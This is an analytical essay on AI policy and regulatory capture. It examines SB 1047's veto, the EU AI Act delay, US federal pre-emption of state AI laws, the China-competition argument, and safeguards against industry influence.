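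But attention to catastrophe had not displaced attention to present harms in general. Discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern in the company documents from the start, and false information and discrimination were the leading safety topics in the research papers. Companies paid more attention to weapons and hacking in the last two years of the period, but researchers still wrote much less about malicious use. The neglected harms come from people using the product too much. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including that companies have little financial incentive to encourage people to disengage. These harms are also harder to detect than a violent image, and a keyword search can miss work that uses other terms.

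State legislation also suggests that concern about frontier models has not simply displaced concern about more immediate harms. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that states were considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions at the same time as bills on frontier models. California passed its companion chatbot law within weeks of SB 53. In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

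Legislative time is scarcer than public concern, so one issue could still delay another in a particular session, but there is little sign that this has happened across AI policy as a whole. Critics can show, however, that some laws use "safety" in a narrow sense and that developers have paid little attention to harms that grow with the use of their products.

### Is competition with China a reason or an excuse?

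The other main dispute is over the claim that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. The article describes this belief as dominant in policy and argues that both companies and governments use it to dismantle rules. The claim about China is one version of the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found to be common in news coverage of AI policy.

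The critics' best evidence is that people use the argument about China against rules that could hardly slow anyone down. Leading the Future has argued that state laws would help China, but California's law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow documents that the leading ones already had. China also regulates its own developers, and they have kept releasing strong models under its rules.

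Those who take the race seriously can cite recent Chinese models as evidence. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with its capabilities and low reported cost, and Moonshot and others have followed. If American rules held back only American developers, customers might turn to models whose makers take fewer precautions. A company can sincerely worry about this, and the concern is stronger for long approval procedures than for a requirement to publish a framework. To judge the concern in a particular case, legislators would need to compare the delay a rule would cause with the size of the American lead.

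Competition with China can also lead to more regulation. According to CSIS, New York's legislators probably had DeepSeek in mind when they extended a draft of the RAISE Act to cheaper models trained using larger ones, a provision they later removed. Anthropic cites China to argue for chip export controls. In June 2026, the federal government blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Developers helped make AI a national security issue, but they don't control what officials conclude from that.

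### When copying a company practice makes sense

Legislators have good reasons to write what companies already do into law. They know the practice is feasible because someone has tried it, and the companies already have staff who understand it. Once breaking a framework carries a fine, a company can no longer quietly ignore it, a safeguard that most AI promises lack according to the economic model of self-restraint. The law also puts the same duty on developers that never made the promise or didn't keep it.

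But when developers write the rules they must follow, the duty is only as strict as they make it. The law may require little new of a careful developer, while a careless one can satisfy much of it with a vague document. Any developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes a reason. Enforcement is another weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations.

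SB 53 is sound policy because it improves on voluntary promises by adding enforcement and incident reports. But it sets a low bar, since it requires less than some companies had already promised.

Legislators could have copied company practice and still asked for much more if they had taken the best example of each part. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a framework that combined the strongest existing practice on every criterion would get about three times the median score.

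The EU code comes closer to this. Its first commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) points out that the code defines this as going beyond best practice. In principle, one company's improvement therefore raises what regulators can expect from the others. California asks developers only to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the industry can agree on weaker practices as well as stronger ones. Each year, state officials must recommend updates to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers, but not to what a framework has to achieve. Raising that standard would take another law, as it did in Illinois.

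## Does the evidence show regulatory capture?

AI developers have influenced which remedies lawmakers consider, and some have lobbied hard against particular bills. This influence amounts to regulatory capture only if it caused a policy that left the public worse off. Nobody has yet shown this for AI policy in California, Brussels or Washington, although the evidence is stronger for some decisions than for others.

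### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. This challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Scholars have linked the article to the phrase "regulatory capture" ever since, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

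Stigler argued that a powerful industry would ask the state for rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out protects existing companies. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. He gave the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

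He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so railways had less reason to oppose heavy trucks in states where the average rail journey was long. Limits were indeed looser in those states. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. But a legislator who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the result for roads doesn't help to show that private interests wrote the rules.

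Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring the purpose of a rule from its effects. Almost every rule helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Under their stricter test, anyone who alleges capture should:

- define the public interest in a way that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
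- show that the industry intended this change and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Two old cases show why motive and benefit aren't enough to prove capture. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to push for abolishing the new federal railway commission, because its members would come to share the railways' views. His letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, shows only what he expected. In 1927, federal regulators refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a later study found no evidence of improper influence by the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

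Moss and Carpenter also distinguish between weak and strong capture. In the simplest version, capture is weak if industry influence makes a rule less valuable but still worth having, and strong if the public would be better off repealing the rule. For example, if a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, losing 20 to industry influence leaves the public 40 better off, so capture is weak. Losing 70 leaves the public 10 worse off, so capture is strong. A law weakened by lobbying can therefore still be worth keeping.

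The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. It is also ambiguous about intent. The list above requires only that companies intended the change in policy, but elsewhere Carpenter and Moss say companies must "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest". A company that sincerely thinks a bill is harmful could meet the first standard but not the second. Internal documents settled the question for tobacco, but few comparable documents about AI lobbying are public, so only the looser standard is practical for now.

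### What the two main studies of AI measured

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and campaign groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

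Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. Someone at a technical research organisation thought the appearance of agreement within an industry had the most influence, because governments often defer to it.

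Most interviewees did not think American AI policy amounted to capture. There was little policy to capture at the time, and much has changed since. For example, only four saw donations as an important channel, because the interviews took place more than a year before the AI super PACs began spending. The sample wasn't random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The counts show how informed outsiders in early 2024 thought companies were trying to influence policy. They don't measure how often companies succeeded.

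The interviews also show how hard it is to define the public interest. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

In 2026, Abeba Birhane and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. They searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

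That total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared because it concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Lobbying that reporters did not cover would not appear in either group.

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Agreement after discussion is better than none, but it doesn't show that another team would reach the same total.

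The list is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. Violating copyright or privacy law was among the most common mechanisms, but a company that breaks a law hasn't necessarily changed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. That goes further than a count of news reports can support. The list is more useful as a guide to where investigators might look.

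### Weakening rules or keeping rivals out

Stigler was mainly worried about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which companies make rules weaker or prevent regulators from enforcing them. They think corrosive capture is probably now the more common kind. The two predict opposite conduct from large AI developers:

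| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| New duties | Large developers ask for licences and costly tests | Large developers oppose them or ask for delays |
| Exemptions for small companies | Large developers resist them | Large developers have little reason to resist them |
| Small rivals | They oppose the large developers' proposals | They often lobby on the same side |

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain how safety rules could protect large developers. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety report cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million but 20% at one earning $10 million. They note that Sam Altman wanted regulation to impose OpenAI's safety standards on developers that might not adopt them voluntarily.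 Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses that it receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though the paper's argument does not flatter those companies.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a broader case against laws written for particular technologies. Dickinson argues that officials who don't understand a technology turn to the companies that do, and those companies recommend rules that match their own practices and that rivals may struggle to follow. He would rather leave most problems to general law on contracts, fraud and negligence. This would give companies fewer rules to capture, but it would also suit companies that want no rules for their technology.

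The think tank R Street applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The name refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. In R Street's version, people who campaign for AI safety are the Baptists. The theory explains how sincere campaigners could help a company that wants to burden its rivals, but anyone applying it has to identify a company that would profit from the rule.

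A rule that is harder on small companies may still be good for the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Vipra and Korinek also point out that intense competition may lead AI developers to neglect safety, so the public can gain from a rule that slightly reduces competition.

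So far, there is much more evidence of attempts to weaken AI rules than to use them against small rivals. Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee dismissed the idea of a regulatory barrier because training a leading model could already cost a billion dollars. The strongest example of a possible entry barrier was the licensing OpenAI called for in 2023, but Altman had turned against government approval by 2025. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it covered only very large models. California's current law applies its strictest duties only to large companies, so it does little to protect them from start-ups.

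Stigler suggested that small companies might have more influence over politicians than over the market. For example, when the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. AI start-ups have a similar advantage because legislators don't want to be seen as hurting them, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz can afford to lobby for them.

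Large developers could still benefit from barriers later. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold for regulating models will cover more and more small companies as the technology advances. Investigators should therefore watch whether large developers oppose attempts to raise the threshold. Companies also accuse each other of capture, and Wei and colleagues note that some of these accusations seem self-serving, as when an investor who wants no regulation calls a rival's support for it a plot against start-ups.

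### California's veto of SB 1047

To apply the test, we assume that the public interest is to prevent serious harm from AI at a reasonable cost. People could argue that this definition neglects innovation or fairness, but it at least matches the goal that Wei and colleagues heard most often.

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 clearly moved policy towards what OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted. The bill would have required outside audits from 2026. California did not pass a law on frontier models until a year later, and that law did not require audits.

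It's less clear that the veto was bad for the public. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and could give people a false sense of security. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for outside audits. But nobody can say whether auditors working under SB 1047 would have found the faults in time, or how many useful products the bill would have kept off the market.

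The companies wanted the veto and worked for it, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist has claimed influence over the governor. But other people also gave Newsom reasons to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress opposed it, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that it would hurt academic research and open-source software. Start-ups and their investors objected for their own reasons. Newsom also had to consider California's economy and tax revenue, which depend heavily on technology companies. In the month before the veto, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, so he was not simply against AI laws.

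The veto is therefore a plausible but unproven case of corrosive capture. An early draft of the veto message, or an account from the governor's staff, would be better evidence if it showed that he meant to sign the bill until the companies intervened. Even then, some people would reasonably argue that the companies had persuaded him of something true.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

Whether EU policy moved in the developers' favour depends on the starting point. The law passed in 2024 was less favourable to developers of general-purpose models than the Commission's proposal of April 2021, because it added separate duties for them. But it was more favourable than an amendment under discussion in 2022, which would have labelled such models high-risk.

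In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes treating laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as a measure of the public interest. Capture then means a departure from what those laws were meant to do. The same approach can work for the EU, but only for the period after the AI Act became law in 2024.

Companies had plenty of access while lawmakers were writing the Act. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Two others independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who went on to advise the French developer Mistral and own shares in it. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct.

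This was the most worrying episode because a former official had a personal stake in the result. But France also wanted a national competitor to American companies and might have taken the same position without him. Germany and Italy had no comparable link to Mistral. Mistral and its allies also won less than they had asked for. The final Act imposed binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models, with a partial exemption for open-source models other than the most powerful.

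In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. This departed from the Act as passed, so it fits Carpenter's measure better. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law.

Frontier developers were not the main companies asking for a delay, though. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour, called for a two-year pause. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the high-risk rules affect them more directly. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began on time that August. Other causes of the delay were Europe's fear of falling behind the United States and China, pressure from the Trump administration, and the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to comply.

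Waiting for the standards was a practical reason for some delay. If the Commission had delayed only until they were ready, there would be no need to explain the delay by capture. A longer delay would need another justification. The European Parliament and national governments must also approve any change to the Act, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to be capture than a regulator's quiet failure to enforce a law.

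### The drive for federal pre-emption

American developers' requests for federal pre-emption are the clearest attempt to weaken existing rules. In 2025, two months after OpenAI and Google made such requests, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no national safety rules to replace them. Under the definition used here, the ban would therefore have left the public with less protection.

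Carpenter and Moss describe a precedent from the 1990s and early 2000s, before the financial crisis, when two federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. They see such decisions as plausible examples of corrosive capture. Those agencies could act without a vote in Congress, but the AI companies needed one and lost. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had asked Congress to drop the ban. The test requires a change in policy, and that did not happen, at least in Congress.

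President Trump's executive order of December 2025 did change federal policy. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. The order also had several causes besides developers' lobbying:

- Officials wanted to beat China and believed that state rules would slow American companies down.
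- The administration objected to some state laws on ideological grounds. The order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force models to give false answers.
- There were many bills to object to. Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI bills introduced in Congress and state legislatures in the first four months of 2025.
- Banks, retailers and other companies that use AI across the country also gain from uniform rules.

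David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, was a technology investor before he joined the administration. This could have given the industry influence without any lobbying. But Trump had promised deregulation before the election, so voters had also chosen a government likely to favour the industry. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar problem with the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that many people considered captured before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A study of the agency found that some of the pressure to favour oil companies came from voters and elected politicians.

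Among the AI cases, the executive order provides the strongest evidence of intent but the weakest evidence of results. The case for corrosive capture would become much stronger if federal lawsuits eventually removed state protections and Congress did not replace them.

### Expertise, disagreement and defeat

People who doubt that AI policy is captured often say that regulators need industry's help, and it is true that nobody else has the same knowledge of unreleased models. Moss and Carpenter describe a theoretical study by Nolan McCarty, which showed that regulators of a complex activity may seem to favour industry even when they are serving the public, because they depend on companies for information. Such regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

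This defence applies to facts about the models but not to judgements about how much danger is acceptable. Officials can also get information from outside testers, such as those who found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

Developers' disagreements make capture harder but don't rule it out. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, part of an industry can capture a policy. On SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta got the veto they wanted, although Anthropic had cautiously supported the bill. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the industry's greatest advantage was appearing to agree, and disagreement weakens that advantage. Once Anthropic supported a safety law, other developers found it harder to argue that no serious company could accept one.

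The companies have also lost important fights over binding duties in the EU, state laws that their trade groups opposed, and attempts in Congress to pre-empt state laws. They would not usually lose such fights if they had captured these governments.

These defeats are still compatible with weak capture, since a company can lose a vote but still have made the law milder by lobbying. California's and New York's laws may be examples. But if both victories and defeats count as signs of capture, no outcome could count against the theory. To show that a law is weakly captured, an investigator would need to identify a provision that companies persuaded legislators to remove and explain why legislators would otherwise have kept it.

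### Which safeguards would help?

Wei and colleagues, Moss and Carpenter, and Birhane and colleagues all propose safeguards. Each works only against particular kinds of influence:

| Safeguard | Influence it would block | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for government technical staff and computing power | Dependence on companies for information | Companies can pay experts more |
| Disclosure of officials' meetings with lobbyists | Private advocacy | It reveals contact but not its effect |
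| Limits on moving between government and industry | Promises of future jobs | They may discourage experts from joining government |
| Earlier access to lawmaking for consumer groups and independent experts | Agenda-setting | It may slow down legislation |
| Staff whose job is to argue against the prevailing view | Officials' adoption of industry's assumptions | Their colleagues may ignore them |
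| Formal review of an agency's failure to act | Quiet non-enforcement | The reviewers may also oppose regulation |
| Duties that increase with a model's capabilities, and help for small developers | Entry barriers | Companies may lobby over the thresholds |

The most useful of these for AI is probably government expertise, because it would also make the others work better. A government evaluator who has tested an unreleased model can say much more about it than a consumer group invited to comment on a bill. It also matters who pays for the expertise. Some companies have helped pay for technical staff in Congress, and the former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought technical advice sometimes made offices less likely to support the strictest rules. That may be because strict rules were often impractical, but legislators would have more reason to trust the advice if the public had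 paid for it.

Disclosure is cheaper and easier to introduce, but most of the interviewees doubted that it would be enough. It would also help researchers, who could compare the dates of meetings with changes to a bill. That comparison would provide some of the evidence on causation that is missing for SB 1047.

Ball suggests that the government authorise several private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, instead of relying on a single government regulator. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition between certifiers might produce better methods, and no single agency would be worth capturing. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on the government being able to recognise poor certification, so the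 plan reduces the need for public expertise but doesn't remove it.

Safeguards against company influence can also leave officials with too much power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that a regulator may become a threat if the state uses it to coerce companies. An agency that can block a model for safety reasons could also block one because its developer had criticised the government. Judicial review can protect against both dangers, since a court can require an agency to explain a decision that favours or punishes a company.
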